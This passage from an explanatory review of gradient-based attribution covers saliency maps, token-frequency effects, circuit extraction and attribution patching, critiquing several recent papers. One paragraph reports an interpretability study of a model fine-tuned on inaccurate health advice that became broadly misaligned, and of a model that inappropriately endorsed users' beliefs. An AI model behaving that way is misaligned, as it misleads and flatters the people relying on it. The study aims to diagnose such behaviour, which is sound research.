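Minimizing this makes the logit slope gently at real images and curve downwards around them, so that each image lies near a peak. They estimated the trace, which measures the curvature, by adding slight noise to an image and recording how much the logit changed. They also trained one network with the curvature pushed upwards to a set limit ("anti-score-matching"), and another with a penalty on only the size of the logit gradient.

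All four networks were 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. To check the implicit density, the experimenters started with random images, repeatedly adjusted them to raise a class's logit, and then ran a separately trained classifier on the results.

| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
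| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |

They then replaced the pixels that had the lowest gradient scores with the average pixel value and measured how accurate the networks remained. If a map is good, the network should be able to do without its lowest-scoring pixels. Networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty did best, and the anti-score-matched network did worst. The anti-score-matched network also had the noisiest maps, although it was more accurate than the score-matched one, so accuracy alone did not explain map quality. Results on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset were similar.

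These results support a link between the density and the maps, but the density may not be what improves the maps. The gradient penalty has no explicit density objective, yet it did at least as well as score matching at generating recognizable images. Smoother gradients may improve both the maps and the implicit density. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why the penalty has this effect.

A further test bears more directly on reliance. Accuracy after pixel replacement depends partly on a network's robustness, so the experimenters used the maps from all four networks to remove pixels from the inputs of a single ordinary network. Maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalized networks were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at predicting which pixels it could do without. A map can therefore do well on this test while containing no information about the network under study. The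 borrowed maps could still be right about what that network relies on, because the networks learned from the same photographs and may well use similar features. But a good result doesn't show that the map came from measuring that reliance.

### When typicality hides the deciding feature

A feature can be typical of a class without helping to distinguish it from others. Suppose an email has a pushiness $x_1$, which averages $+1$ in spam and $-1$ in genuine mail, and a length $x_2$ in hundreds of words, which averages 3 in both. Within each class the two are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. If the spam logit equals the log-density of spam (up to a constant), then

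$$f_{\text{spam}}(x) = -\tfrac12\big[(x_1-1)^2 + (x_2-3)^2\big], \qquad \nabla f_{\text{spam}} = (1-x_1,\; 3-x_2)$$

The difference between this logit and the matching one for genuine mail is $2x_1$. This doesn't depend on length, so changing the length can never affect the prediction.

| Email | Probability of spam | Gradient of spam logit | Gradient of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushy and short, (1, 1) | 0.88 | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
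| Pushy and of average length, (1, 3) | 0.88 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

For the short email, the gradient of the spam logit assigns the entire score to length and none to pushiness, although pushiness alone decides the prediction. Lengthening the email to 300 words changes the score but not what the filter relies on, so class typicality confounds the score. The gradient shrinks as the email becomes more typical of the class, because a typical input is already near the spam logit's peak, so a large score may mean that a feature is unusual for the class.

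In an image, the analogous result would be a map that neatly outlines a husky without showing what distinguishes it from a wolf. The watermark experiments suggested that edges can also produce tidy maps, so a well-placed outline is weak evidence about what the model uses to tell classes apart.

It is less clear how much this affects ordinary networks. Their implicit density models images poorly in at least one respect, since the ordinary network in Srinivas and Fleuret's tests gave noisy photographs a higher density than the originals. The weight penalty discussed above also counteracts the confound. If the two logits in the email example had to average to a constant, the spam logit would become $x_1$, and length would disappear from its gradient. The risk is greater in networks deliberately trained to model their inputs, which also have the clearest maps. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against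 using logit gradients for interpretation, but recommend networks trained this way to anyone who must use those gradients. Their experiments did not vary the typicality of individual images while holding reliance fixed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Directions that real inputs never take

Differences and log-odds remove the freedom to shift all the logits together, but gradients also depend on how a model behaves when one feature changes and the others stay put. In real data that may never happen. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) illustrates the problem with a forecast based on two past readings, where the second is always a fixed multiple $\delta$ of the first. It compares the models

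$$f_1(x) = \beta x_2, \qquad f_3(x) = \beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1)$$

The bracket is zero for every real input, so the models always make the same predictions, but the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 0 for $f_1$ and $-\gamma\delta$ for $f_3$. For example, with $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.5$, both models predict 1 at the input $(2, 1)$, but their gradients are $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.25, 1.5)$. Averaging gradients along a path doesn't remove the difference, since integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.5, 1.5)$. In the paper's test, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and two forms of integrated gradients all gave $x_1$ a score of zero under $f_1$ and between 0.20 and 0.25 under $f_3$.

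The paper counts the scores under $f_3$ as errors because it holds that an input should score zero if it adds nothing once the other inputs are known. That standard is too strict here. Each reading determines the other, so neither adds anything once the other is known, and both would have to score zero even though the forecast depends on them. Changing $x_1$ alone changes the output of $f_3$, as the gradient indicates. Whether that counts as reliance depends on whether the intervention has to produce a realistic input.

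If it does, the derivative can be taken along the direction in which the data vary. Raising $x_1$ by a small amount and $x_2$ by half as much changes both forecasts at a rate of 0.5. This gives the models equal scores but can't separate the contributions of the two readings. The paper favors methods that replace a reading with a value that is plausible given the others, but these made the opposite mistake. Two of them, FIT and WinIT, correctly gave $x_1$ zero under $f_3$, but also gave it zero under a model that used it directly, on data where the readings could vary separately.

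Image classifiers respond to unrealistic changes. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate which small changes keep a photograph realistic. Ordinary ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 reacted more strongly to random changes in unrealistic directions than in realistic ones. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) found that the loss gradients of ordinarily trained models align poorly with the realistic directions.

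Training for robustness reduces this sensitivity. As Srinivas and colleagues strengthened this training, the response to unrealistic changes fell first, while the response to realistic ones stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, the response to realistic changes also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply. At an intermediate strength, the gradients looked most like the log-density gradients estimated by a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

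That resemblance doesn't settle whether the gradients show what decides between classes, because the diffusion model's gradients also cover features that all classes share. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the probability gradients of the best possible classifier highlight only the "signal" and not the "distractor", the part of the image that is independent of the label. The distractor must also be unrelated to the signal for this result to hold, since the footer links in the suppressor example were independent of the label and the perfect filter still used them. They also tested trained networks by adding the letter "A" to handwritten digits as a distractor. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the gap was much larger for a robust network. This agrees with the BlockMNIST result, in which adversarial training removed the uninformative square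 from the maps.

A saliency map from an adversarially trained network can look clean and still change noticeably while the prediction hardly changes. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them more stable under added image noise. But the maps changed more relative to changes in the logits. On Fashion MNIST, this measure of instability rose from 11.0 to 13.1 for the plain gradient, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89.9% to 79.9%. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training reduced the instability to 11.8.

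### The same function with different parameters

Another weakness of gradients with respect to a model's parameters is that they can differ between parameter values that produce the same function. If a model computes $abx$, the values $a = b = 2$ and $a = 20$, $b = 0.2$ give identical outputs. But the derivative of the output with respect to $a$, which is $bx$, falls from $2x$ to $0.2x$, while the derivative with respect to $b$, which is $ax$, rises from $2x$ to $20x$.

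Language models contain many such products. An attention head, the component that determines how much each word draws on the others, multiplies a query matrix by a key matrix. Multiplying the first by $c$ and dividing the second by $c$ leaves every logit unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves that, as long as the gradients are not zero, rescalings of this kind can produce any ranking of the heads by gradient norm.

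Kim then tested whether rescaling changes decisions based on these norms. Each test confirmed that the rescaled model made the same predictions, then compared the rankings of heads by gradient norm before and after rescaling. Across 66 tests on layers of text classifiers, a median of one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three. Ranking the heads by ablation gave the same top three before and after rescaling in every test, so parameter scale confounds the raw gradient norm.

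Rescaling can greatly affect the results of removing heads by gradient size. In one sentiment classifier, Kim removed the 22 heads (15%) with the smallest gradients, using one list from the original model and another from a rescaled version. The lists differed in four heads. Accuracy after removal was 50.92% with the original model's list, about the level of guessing, and 94.84% with the rescaled version's list. This was the largest gap in 14 such tests, and Kim chose the rescalings deliberately. Public models needed only mild rescaling, by factors between 0.84 and 1.08, to balance their paired matrices. Mild rescalings produced a gap of 17.89 percentage points on a paraphrase task but less than one point on the sentiment task.

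Input gradients don't have this problem, because they depend only on the function. For parameter gradients, one remedy is to multiply each gradient's norm by the norm of its parameters. In the small example, the product is $4x$ for both $a$ and $b$, before and after the change. Another remedy is to balance the paired matrices before computing gradients. Both remedies gave the same top three heads in all 66 tests. But a ranking that doesn't change under rescaling can still be bad, and Kim notes that removing the heads chosen after balancing sometimes harmed accuracy too.

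## Common and rare tokens

A language model stores a separate list of parameters, called an embedding, for each token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) and looks it up whenever the token occurs. The size of the embedding gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to those parameters, may therefore depend directly on how common the token is. Two papers disagree about whether this gradient is larger for rare or common tokens.

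### Opposite results for embedding gradients

Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024), in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, report that aggregated embedding gradients fall as token frequency rises. Their aim was to make published text useless for training. They insert rare words that are strongly associated with a label, so that a model learns those words instead of the task. For a token $i$ that occurs $f_i$ times, they add up the gradients from every occurrence $j$ in every training epoch $t$ and take the length of the total:

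$$\phi(E_i) = \Big\| \sum_{t}\sum_{j=1}^{f_i} \nabla E_{i,j}^{t} \Big\|$$

In one experiment, a small sentiment classifier was trained for ten epochs on reviews and tweets. The gradients were stored after each epoch, and the tokens were grouped by frequency. The aggregated gradient was smaller for more frequent tokens. But the paper's notation also includes a sum over all the tokens in a group, and there are far more rare tokens than common ones. The description of the experiment doesn't make clear whether the plotted values are group totals. If they are, the rare groups could have larger values just because they have more members.

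Their theoretical argument is weak. They start from the fact that an event with probability $P$ carries information $-\log P$, assume that the gradient is proportional to this, and conclude that the gradient approaches zero as a token's count grows. But information depends on a token's share of the text, not on its count. A token that makes up 5% of a text carries $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$ units of information however long the text is.

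Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, argue that rare tokens get far less gradient, which leaves their embeddings undertrained. An input embedding receives a gradient only when its token appears in the current batch. If the token fills a share $f_v$ of all positions, each batch holds $B$ sequences of $T$ tokens, and $G^2$ limits the squared size of a gradient, then over $\tau$ training steps

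$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s=1}^{\tau} \|\nabla_{e_v} L_s\|^2\Big] \le \tau f_v B T G^2$$

For a model trained on 200 billion tokens, they estimate 1,660 updates for the rarest tokens and 1.66 billion for the most common, and describe the disparity in gradient signal as six orders of magnitude. But the larger figure counts occurrences, and an embedding gets at most one update per step. With 16,384 tokens per batch, training takes about 12.2 million steps, so the most common tokens get about 7,400 times as many updates as the rarest. The gap in gradient signal may be wider, because each update for the most common tokens combines gradients from about 136 occurrences, but the size of that gap depends on how much those gradients cancel out.

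Jaiswal and colleagues illustrate undertraining with embedding lengths rather than measured gradients. In a billion-parameter model, common tokens had longer embeddings than rare tokens, and the embeddings of rare tokens shrank as training continued. A penalty on large weights could also cause this shrinkage, since it can keep acting between a rare token's few updates.

### Three ways to aggregate the same gradients

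The two results are compatible because the papers aggregate gradients differently. The one-word spam filter shows this if we treat the weight on "prize" as an embedding with a single number. Take 1,000 training emails, a consistency of 0.9 and no penalty, and stop training after 1,000 steps as before. The gradients at that point are:

| Frequency | Average size per occurrence | Size of the sum | Sum of squared sizes |
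|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | below 0.1 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 6.2 | 9.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.43 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

For the most common word, the 1,000 gradients from spam and genuine emails almost exactly cancel, so their sum is near zero. Squared gradients can't cancel, so their total grows with the number of occurrences. The rarest word has the largest average because the filter has learned the least about it.

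Java and colleagues measure the size of a sum of gradients, while the quantity in *TIDE* is closer to a sum of squared gradients, although gradients can still cancel within a batch. The result also depends on when the gradients are recorded. With plain gradient descent, each step moves the weight by a fixed multiple of its gradient, so the sum of the gradients over all steps is proportional to the final weight. That sum is largest for the most common word, whose weight is 2.20 (the rarest word's is 0.35). Java and colleagues stored gradients after each epoch, by which time a model has had many chances to learn common tokens.

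Neither paper tests whether gradients reflect reliance on a token, and the filter shows why a gradient's size alone could mislead. The rarest word's average gradient is more than twice as large as the most common word's, but the filter relies on the rarest word about a sixth as much. Multiplying each average by the word's weight gives 0.15 for the rarest word and 0.40 for the most common, which matches the order of reliance. The gradient of the logit with respect to this one-number embedding is 1 for every word, so multiplying it by the embedding gives exactly the effect of deleting the word. Attribution methods that report only the length of an embedding gradient omit this multiplication.

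### Circuits for copying common and rare tokens

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied token frequency by keeping a task fixed and changing only the tokens. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each token occurred in it.

The task is to continue a repeated sequence. The model reads five random tokens, a target, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again, and must predict the target. All the tokens in a sequence come from one of four frequency bands, or from a control set that mixes the bands in proportion to natural frequency. The experimenters used only lowercase tokens and matched their lengths across bands. Each band covers about a 3.5-fold range of frequencies, so the four together cover about a 150-fold range, far narrower than the range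 in *TIDE*.

For each model and condition, the researchers extracted three circuits, each from a fresh sample of tokens, for a total of 75 circuits. A circuit is a sub-network said to carry out a task, here made up of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, which process each token position separately. The main extraction method, ACDC, used activation patching, which is an intervention and not a gradient score. It replaces the signal on one connection with the signal from a corrupted sequence whose repeated tokens no longer match. If the output probabilities stay close enough to those of the full model, ACDC discards the connection and moves on to the next.

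In the four larger models, circuits tended to be larger for rare tokens than for common ones. In the largest model, circuits for the rarest band kept 3.2% of all connections, compared with 2.5% for the most common band. But the differences in size across bands were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the smallest model showed the opposite trend.

The circuits also contained different connections. The table gives the overlap between pairs of circuits (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) and the circuits' accuracy on the condition they came from and on the others.

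| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Two circuits from the same band differ almost as much as two from different bands, so most of the variation comes from how the circuits are extracted. Yet the circuits work nearly as well on other bands as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization".

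In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The average accuracies don't show this asymmetry. The rarer bands' own circuits averaged about 83% on those bands, so rare tokens seem to need some connections that ACDC removes when run on common tokens. Rare tokens could need these connections without having a separate mechanism, because the rarer bands' larger circuits contain more of the routes that help with copying in general.

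### The shared core and small differences

In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover almost all of the circuits' accuracy. Keeping only connections found in all five recovered much less, just 14% in the largest model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then added "band-specific" connections to this stricter core. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band the connections came from and by 0.733 on the others. They define band-specific connections as those found in only one condition, but in every model the reported gain equals the entire accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit. This suggests that they added everything outside the core, including connections shared by several bands. If so, the test would show that whole circuits work across bands, but it would not isolate the effect of connections unique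 to one band.

Circuits still had a small, statistically significant advantage on their own condition in all five models, between 0.016 and 0.029 in accuracy. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. That estimate treats 15 comparisons as independent, but they come from only three samples of tokens, so the test's real sensitivity is less certain.

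Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the advantage to the way they replaced signals. It disappeared when they set the removed signals to zero, but this also reduced the accuracy of the three largest models to almost nothing, which left little to compare. When they used average signals instead, the advantage was not statistically significant, but the estimates for those three models were larger than before, at about 0.05 to 0.07. A little specialization therefore remains possible.

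To check that their procedure could find real specialization, they trained ten small models on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules, and ablation confirmed that six of these used different groups of components for each. In those six, the extracted circuits averaged 99.9% accuracy on their own rule and 57.7% on the other. The procedure can therefore detect two clearly separate mechanisms, but this doesn't show that it would detect a subtle difference within one.

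A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how it is tested. An edge-level test keeps only the selected connections, while a source-level test keeps every outgoing connection from any component with at least one selected connection. For the strict core of the largest model, accuracy was 0.12 at edge level and 0.97 at source level. In the smallest model, it was 0.30 and 0.51. Source-level accuracy therefore includes the contribution of connections that the extraction method rejected.

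In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, where the model had to choose between "is" and "are", circuits also worked across bands. Circuits for rare tokens were not consistently larger on this task, so the size difference may be specific to copying.

### Gradient scores for the same connections

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the copying study with EAP-IG, a gradient-based method that applies integrated gradients to connections. They scored every connection in all 75 conditions and kept the highest-ranked ones. At the same size as the ACDC circuits, the resulting circuits reached 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. The gradient ranking performed poorly, but this test requires the selected connections to work together, which a ranking of individual connections doesn't guarantee.

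They therefore also compared larger gradient-based circuits that recovered at least half of the model's accuracy. These had an advantage of 0.8 to 4.6 percentage points on their own condition. Across all circuit sizes, the advantage was at most 4.6 points and in some settings was negative. Neither the patching circuits nor the gradient circuits showed strong specialization by frequency, though the two methods often selected different connections.

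The gradient ranking also helps to explain why circuits differ. Between 59% and 84% of the connections unique to one condition ranked too low to be included in a gradient-based circuit of the same size, compared with 20% to 32% of the connections shared by all conditions. A slight change in the input can easily move connections near a cut-off in or out of a circuit. The top-ranked components for rare and common tokens might therefore differ even if the model processes both in the same way.

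A more detailed check did find a small frequency effect in the gradient scores. For connections that two circuits shared, the experimenters compared how the scores were distributed over the five repeated tokens. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.994 within a band and 0.990 between bands, on a measure where 1 means identical distributions. The difference was statistically significant in every model. The experimenters did not measure whether the models' reliance on those positions also differed.

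These experiments can't show whether rare tokens have inflated gradient scores overall, because doubling every score for rare tokens would leave the rankings and circuits unchanged. A test for inflation would compare each connection's gradient score with the effect of patching it, separately for each band. The software recorded only whether ACDC kept or discarded each connection, so the stored results don't allow that comparison.

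### Frequency in the model's representations

Internal representations can also reflect how common a token was in training, even when the task doesn't depend on frequency. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify a token's frequency band from its embedding. It was right 46% to 54% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Using the models' later internal states, accuracy reached 74% in the largest model. A measure of representation similarity could therefore separate common and rare tokens even though the model performs the same copying task on both.

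To test whether this difference affects the answer, they took the internal state at the final position of one sequence and inserted it into another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, whether or not the sequences came from the same band. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it may appear, because the swap worked best in the later layers, where the state may already contain the answer. Different earlier computations could still produce interchangeable states.

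The models' intermediate predictions reached the final answer later for rare tokens, about 78% to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common ones. A method that gives later layers higher scores for rare tokens might therefore be measuring a real difference in processing.

Frequency can also determine whether a representation forms. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that two language models represent a factual relation in a simple, linear form only if its subject and object occurred together often enough in training. A frequency effect in an attribution score could then reflect a real difference in what the model can use.

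### Preferences for particular tokens and positions

An attribution method may also give certain tokens higher scores for reasons unrelated to the task. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for this by training classifiers on artificial texts of 20 tokens in random order. One data set used only periods and commas, another used "table", "the" and periods, and a third used a different punctuation mark at every position. The labels were random and split equally, so the classifiers had nothing useful to learn.

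The experimenters trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, as classifiers, each from ten random starting points. As expected, the classifiers performed at chance level on new texts. The experimenters then applied six attribution methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, each of these multiplied by the input, LIME, and a form of SHAP. For each text, they recorded only the highest-scoring token. If there were no bias, these tokens would be spread evenly over the 20 positions and over equally common types of token.

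On texts made up of periods and commas, the plain gradient for ModernBERT strongly favored the first position. Integrated gradients favored positions more evenly but selected periods more often than commas. Models with a strong position bias tended to have a weak token bias, and vice versa. ModernBERT was not consistently less biased than BERT.

Kamp and colleagues measured preferences with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They compared each method's choices with an even distribution, with other methods' choices, and between training runs. A randomization test showed that, for every combination of model, method and data set, the choices varied more between training runs than chance would explain. On both the artificial texts and natural sentences about cause and effect, the method that differed most from the others was also the most biased.

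This design separates attribution preferences from frequency and label consistency in the task's own training data. With periods and commas, each token is about equally frequent and appears with each label about half the time. The design doesn't remove the influence of earlier training on ordinary text, where some punctuation marks are much more common than others. A classifier that performs at chance could also respond strongly to the first token, in which case the plain gradient would correctly highlight it.

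Different methods gave different results for the same trained model, so the model alone can't explain every preference. But the plain gradient and integrated gradients measure the effects of different changes, so both could be accurate and still disagree. Recording only the top token can also make a slight preference look large. If the first token always scores 0.051 and the other 19 always score 0.050, the method will choose the first position every time, although the scores are almost equal.

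## Gradient rankings of model components checked by ablation

Ranking a model's components by gradient avoids a separate ablation run for each one, which can save a lot of computation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count about 2.7 billion neuron activations when a 70-billion-parameter language model reads a 1,024-token prompt. They study attribution patching, which gives a first-order estimate of the effect of activation patching by multiplying the gradient by the difference between a component's activations on two prompts. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component.

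### When the estimate fails

Attention heads often operate in flat regions of the softmax, which divides a head's attention between tokens and flattens out when one token gets nearly all the weight. Suppose a head attends to two tokens and the first one's score is 6 higher, which gives it a weight of 0.998. If patching makes its score 6 lower than the other's instead, the weight falls to 0.002, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.03. Kramár and colleagues avoid this error by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps.

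Large changes cause errors in gradient estimates even where the slope isn't flat. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, which both depend on the same input. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a query of $4x$, a key of $5x$ and $x = 3$. The product is 180, so setting $x$ to zero lowers it by 180, but the gradient estimate is a fall of 360.

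Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct such errors with the curvature $H$ of the output. For a change $\delta$, they add

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

In the example, $H = 40$ and $\delta = -3$, so the correction is +180 and the estimate becomes exact. In a real network some error remains. If the correction is as large as the original estimate, that estimate may have the wrong sign. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error came from the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

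Small errors also matter when a component's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates that reduction by 10%, the estimated total effect is 0.01.

Backup components, which compensate for a missing one, can make a gradient too large. Suppose one head contributes $a = 1$ to the output, and a later head makes up any shortfall below 0.9:

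$$F = a + \max(0,\; 0.9 - a)$$

The slope is 1, so the gradient predicts that removing the first head will lower the output by 1. The actual fall is 0.1.

When the redundant parts are already active, however, the gradient can be close to zero. In an example from Edin and colleagues, two tokens carry the same information and each gets half of a head's attention. Removing one attention score shifts the weight to the other token and leaves the output unchanged. The gradient for each score is also zero, which matches the effect of removing that score alone, but removing both scores changes the output. Edin and colleagues found close approximations to this situation in every input they examined. They modified the gradient to estimate joint effects instead, and they note that the choice between the two versions depends on the causal question.

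### Tests of gradient estimates

Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with exact patching on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the components with the largest effects using less compute than the other approximations they tried. Most of the tests used a single pair of prompts. They didn't measure how often the method overrates a component, because patching the top candidates exactly would expose those mistakes.

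Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that tests whether highly ranked components work together. It keeps the top-ranked connections and patches all the others with activations from an altered prompt. If $f(k)$ is the share of the model's preference for the correct answer that remains when a proportion $k$ of the connections is kept, the score is

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk$$

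A score can exceed 1 because a good ranking can leave out connections that work against the correct answer. The table shows results from Edin and colleagues, including the average over all tasks and models. In the name task, a model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave something away, and must predict "Mary" as the recipient.

| Ranking method | Average | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen |
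|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Attribution patching | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Modified gradients (GIM) | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | – | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

Integrated gradients did much better than chance, although it performed poorly on the small token-copying circuits discussed earlier. Plain attribution patching was no better than random on one task. Exact patching measures reliance on each connection perfectly, yet it scored lower than integrated gradients on both Qwen tasks. A good benchmark score therefore shows that a method selects connections that work well together, but not that it estimates individual ablations accurately. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that a more recent method, which learns its rankings, placed first on the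 benchmark's leaderboard for connections.

At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used gradients to find internal causes of bad behavior. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as combinations of many directions, called latents. Theirs typically has about two million, too many to ablate individually. They estimated how much the loss on a completion would rise if they set the activation along a latent's direction $d$ to its average:

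$$\Delta L \approx -(g \cdot d)\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d\big)$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $\bar a$ its average over many prompts and $g$ the gradient of the loss.

The first test used a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, which had made it misbehave more broadly. The researchers collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions, each pair from the same prompt, and selected the 100 latents whose attribution scores differed most between the two kinds of completion. They checked these latents by steering, which meant adding them to an aligned model's activations or subtracting them from the misaligned model's. GPT-5 then graded the new completions. More of these latents changed the behavior than in a comparison set of the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models. A second test, with 148 pairs of completions from a model that sometimes endorsed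 users' beliefs inappropriately, gave a similar result. The same latent, associated with provocative text, ranked first in both tests.

Steering shows that a latent can produce a behavior, but not how much the original completions depended on that latent. Dupre la Tour and Mossing could have measured this dependence by ablating the 100 selected latents exactly, but they don't report doing so. Their scores may also partly reflect input fit, because the scores use the gradient of the loss.

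### Reversing and sorting lists

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, reports a large gap between gradients and ablation. Ye trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven whole numbers from 1 to 99. Each model had 20 components, with four attention heads and one MLP block in each of four layers. Ye tested the models on lists of eight to eleven numbers, aiming for a length at which the model got between 20% and 75% of the lists exactly right. The study used ten sorting models and nine reversal models, each trained from a different random start.

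The gradient score of component $i$ was

$$G_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_i}}\,\big\|\nabla_{W_i} L_b\big\|$$

where $L_b$ is the loss on one of $B = 50$ batches of test lists, and $W_i$ contains $N_i$ of the component's weights. For the ablation score, Ye replaced the component's output with its average value, or with zero, and recorded the fall in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations between the two scores.

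| Task | Average ablation | Zero ablation | Range across models (average ablation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.59 to 0.82 |
| Sorting | 0.27 | 0.34 | −0.18 to 0.64 |

With only 20 components, a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. All nine reversal models pass that threshold, but only three of the ten sorting models do. The correlation of −0.18 in one model could easily be chance, although Ye describes the gradient in that model as inversely predictive.

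Ye then picked out components whose gradient and ablation ranks differed by at least six places. Those that rank higher by gradient are "Gradient Bloats", and those that rank higher by ablation are "Hidden Heroes". Across the sorting models, 21 of the 35 heads classified as Bloats were in the second layer, and 17 of the 31 classified as Heroes were in the last layer.

Removing the top two Heroes from the reversal models lowered accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with 10.1 for the top two Bloats, the components whose gradient scores supposedly overstated their importance. On sorting, removing the Heroes lowered accuracy by 13.9 points and removing the Bloats lowered it by 25.4, so the Bloats were more important as a pair.

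In another test on sorting, removing Bloat heads one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 points each, and removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Models had 3.5 Bloat heads on average. If the joint test removed all of these and nothing else, the individual falls add up to about 11 points, and the joint fall is about four times as large. Ye calls the joint damage 14 times what the individual results predict, but this compares it with the average individual fall instead of the sum, which would be the natural prediction.

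### Redundancy and its rivals

Ye's explanation is that the early heads form a redundant circuit, in which every head receives a gradient signal even though the model can do without any one of them. The joint ablations support the redundancy claim and make the high gradient scores look less mistaken, since the model relies on these heads as a group.

However, redundancy doesn't necessarily produce large gradients. In the example with two equally useful tokens, it produced a gradient of zero. A backup that takes over only after a large change could explain the result, but Ye didn't test for one and presents the link between redundancy and gradients as a hypothesis.

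The choice of score may account for part of the gap. Ye used the size of the weight gradients rather than the attribution-patching estimate, so the score leaves out how much a component's activation would change under ablation. Kim showed that rescaling paired weight matrices can also reorder such scores without changing the model's predictions. Depth also matters, since the average gradient size for heads in the sorting models was 0.172 in the second layer and 0.052 in the last. Calculating the correlations within each layer would show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

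Input fit is another possible cause. The sorting models got about 29% of the test lists wrong on average, and these errors have large label residuals, so they can dominate the loss gradient. Ablation measures how many correct answers the model loses. A head that helps mainly with lists the model sorts correctly could therefore have a small gradient and a large ablation effect. Computing gradients separately for correct and incorrect lists would test this.

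The data don't rule out training frequency or label consistency either. Only the longest training lists have a seventh number, so heads that handle later positions may get less training. A number's value gives some information about its final position in sorting, where the lowest numbers usually end up at the same end of the list, but none in reversal, at least if the lists are random. The two tasks therefore differ in label consistency as well as in the computation they require. Ye didn't vary any of the three factors within a task.

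### A reward-model comparison without gradients

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, also attributes a gap to redundancy. The study concerns reward models, which score responses so that developers can train language models on human preferences. The reward is a weighted sum of the final internal state $h$:

$$r = w^{\top} h + b$$

Each attention or MLP block adds its output to this state, so Nadaf calculates a block's attribution by applying the weights $w$ to its output. This decomposes the reward directly and needs no backward pass. It is equivalent to gradient times activation with every path through later blocks removed, so it measures only a block's direct effect.

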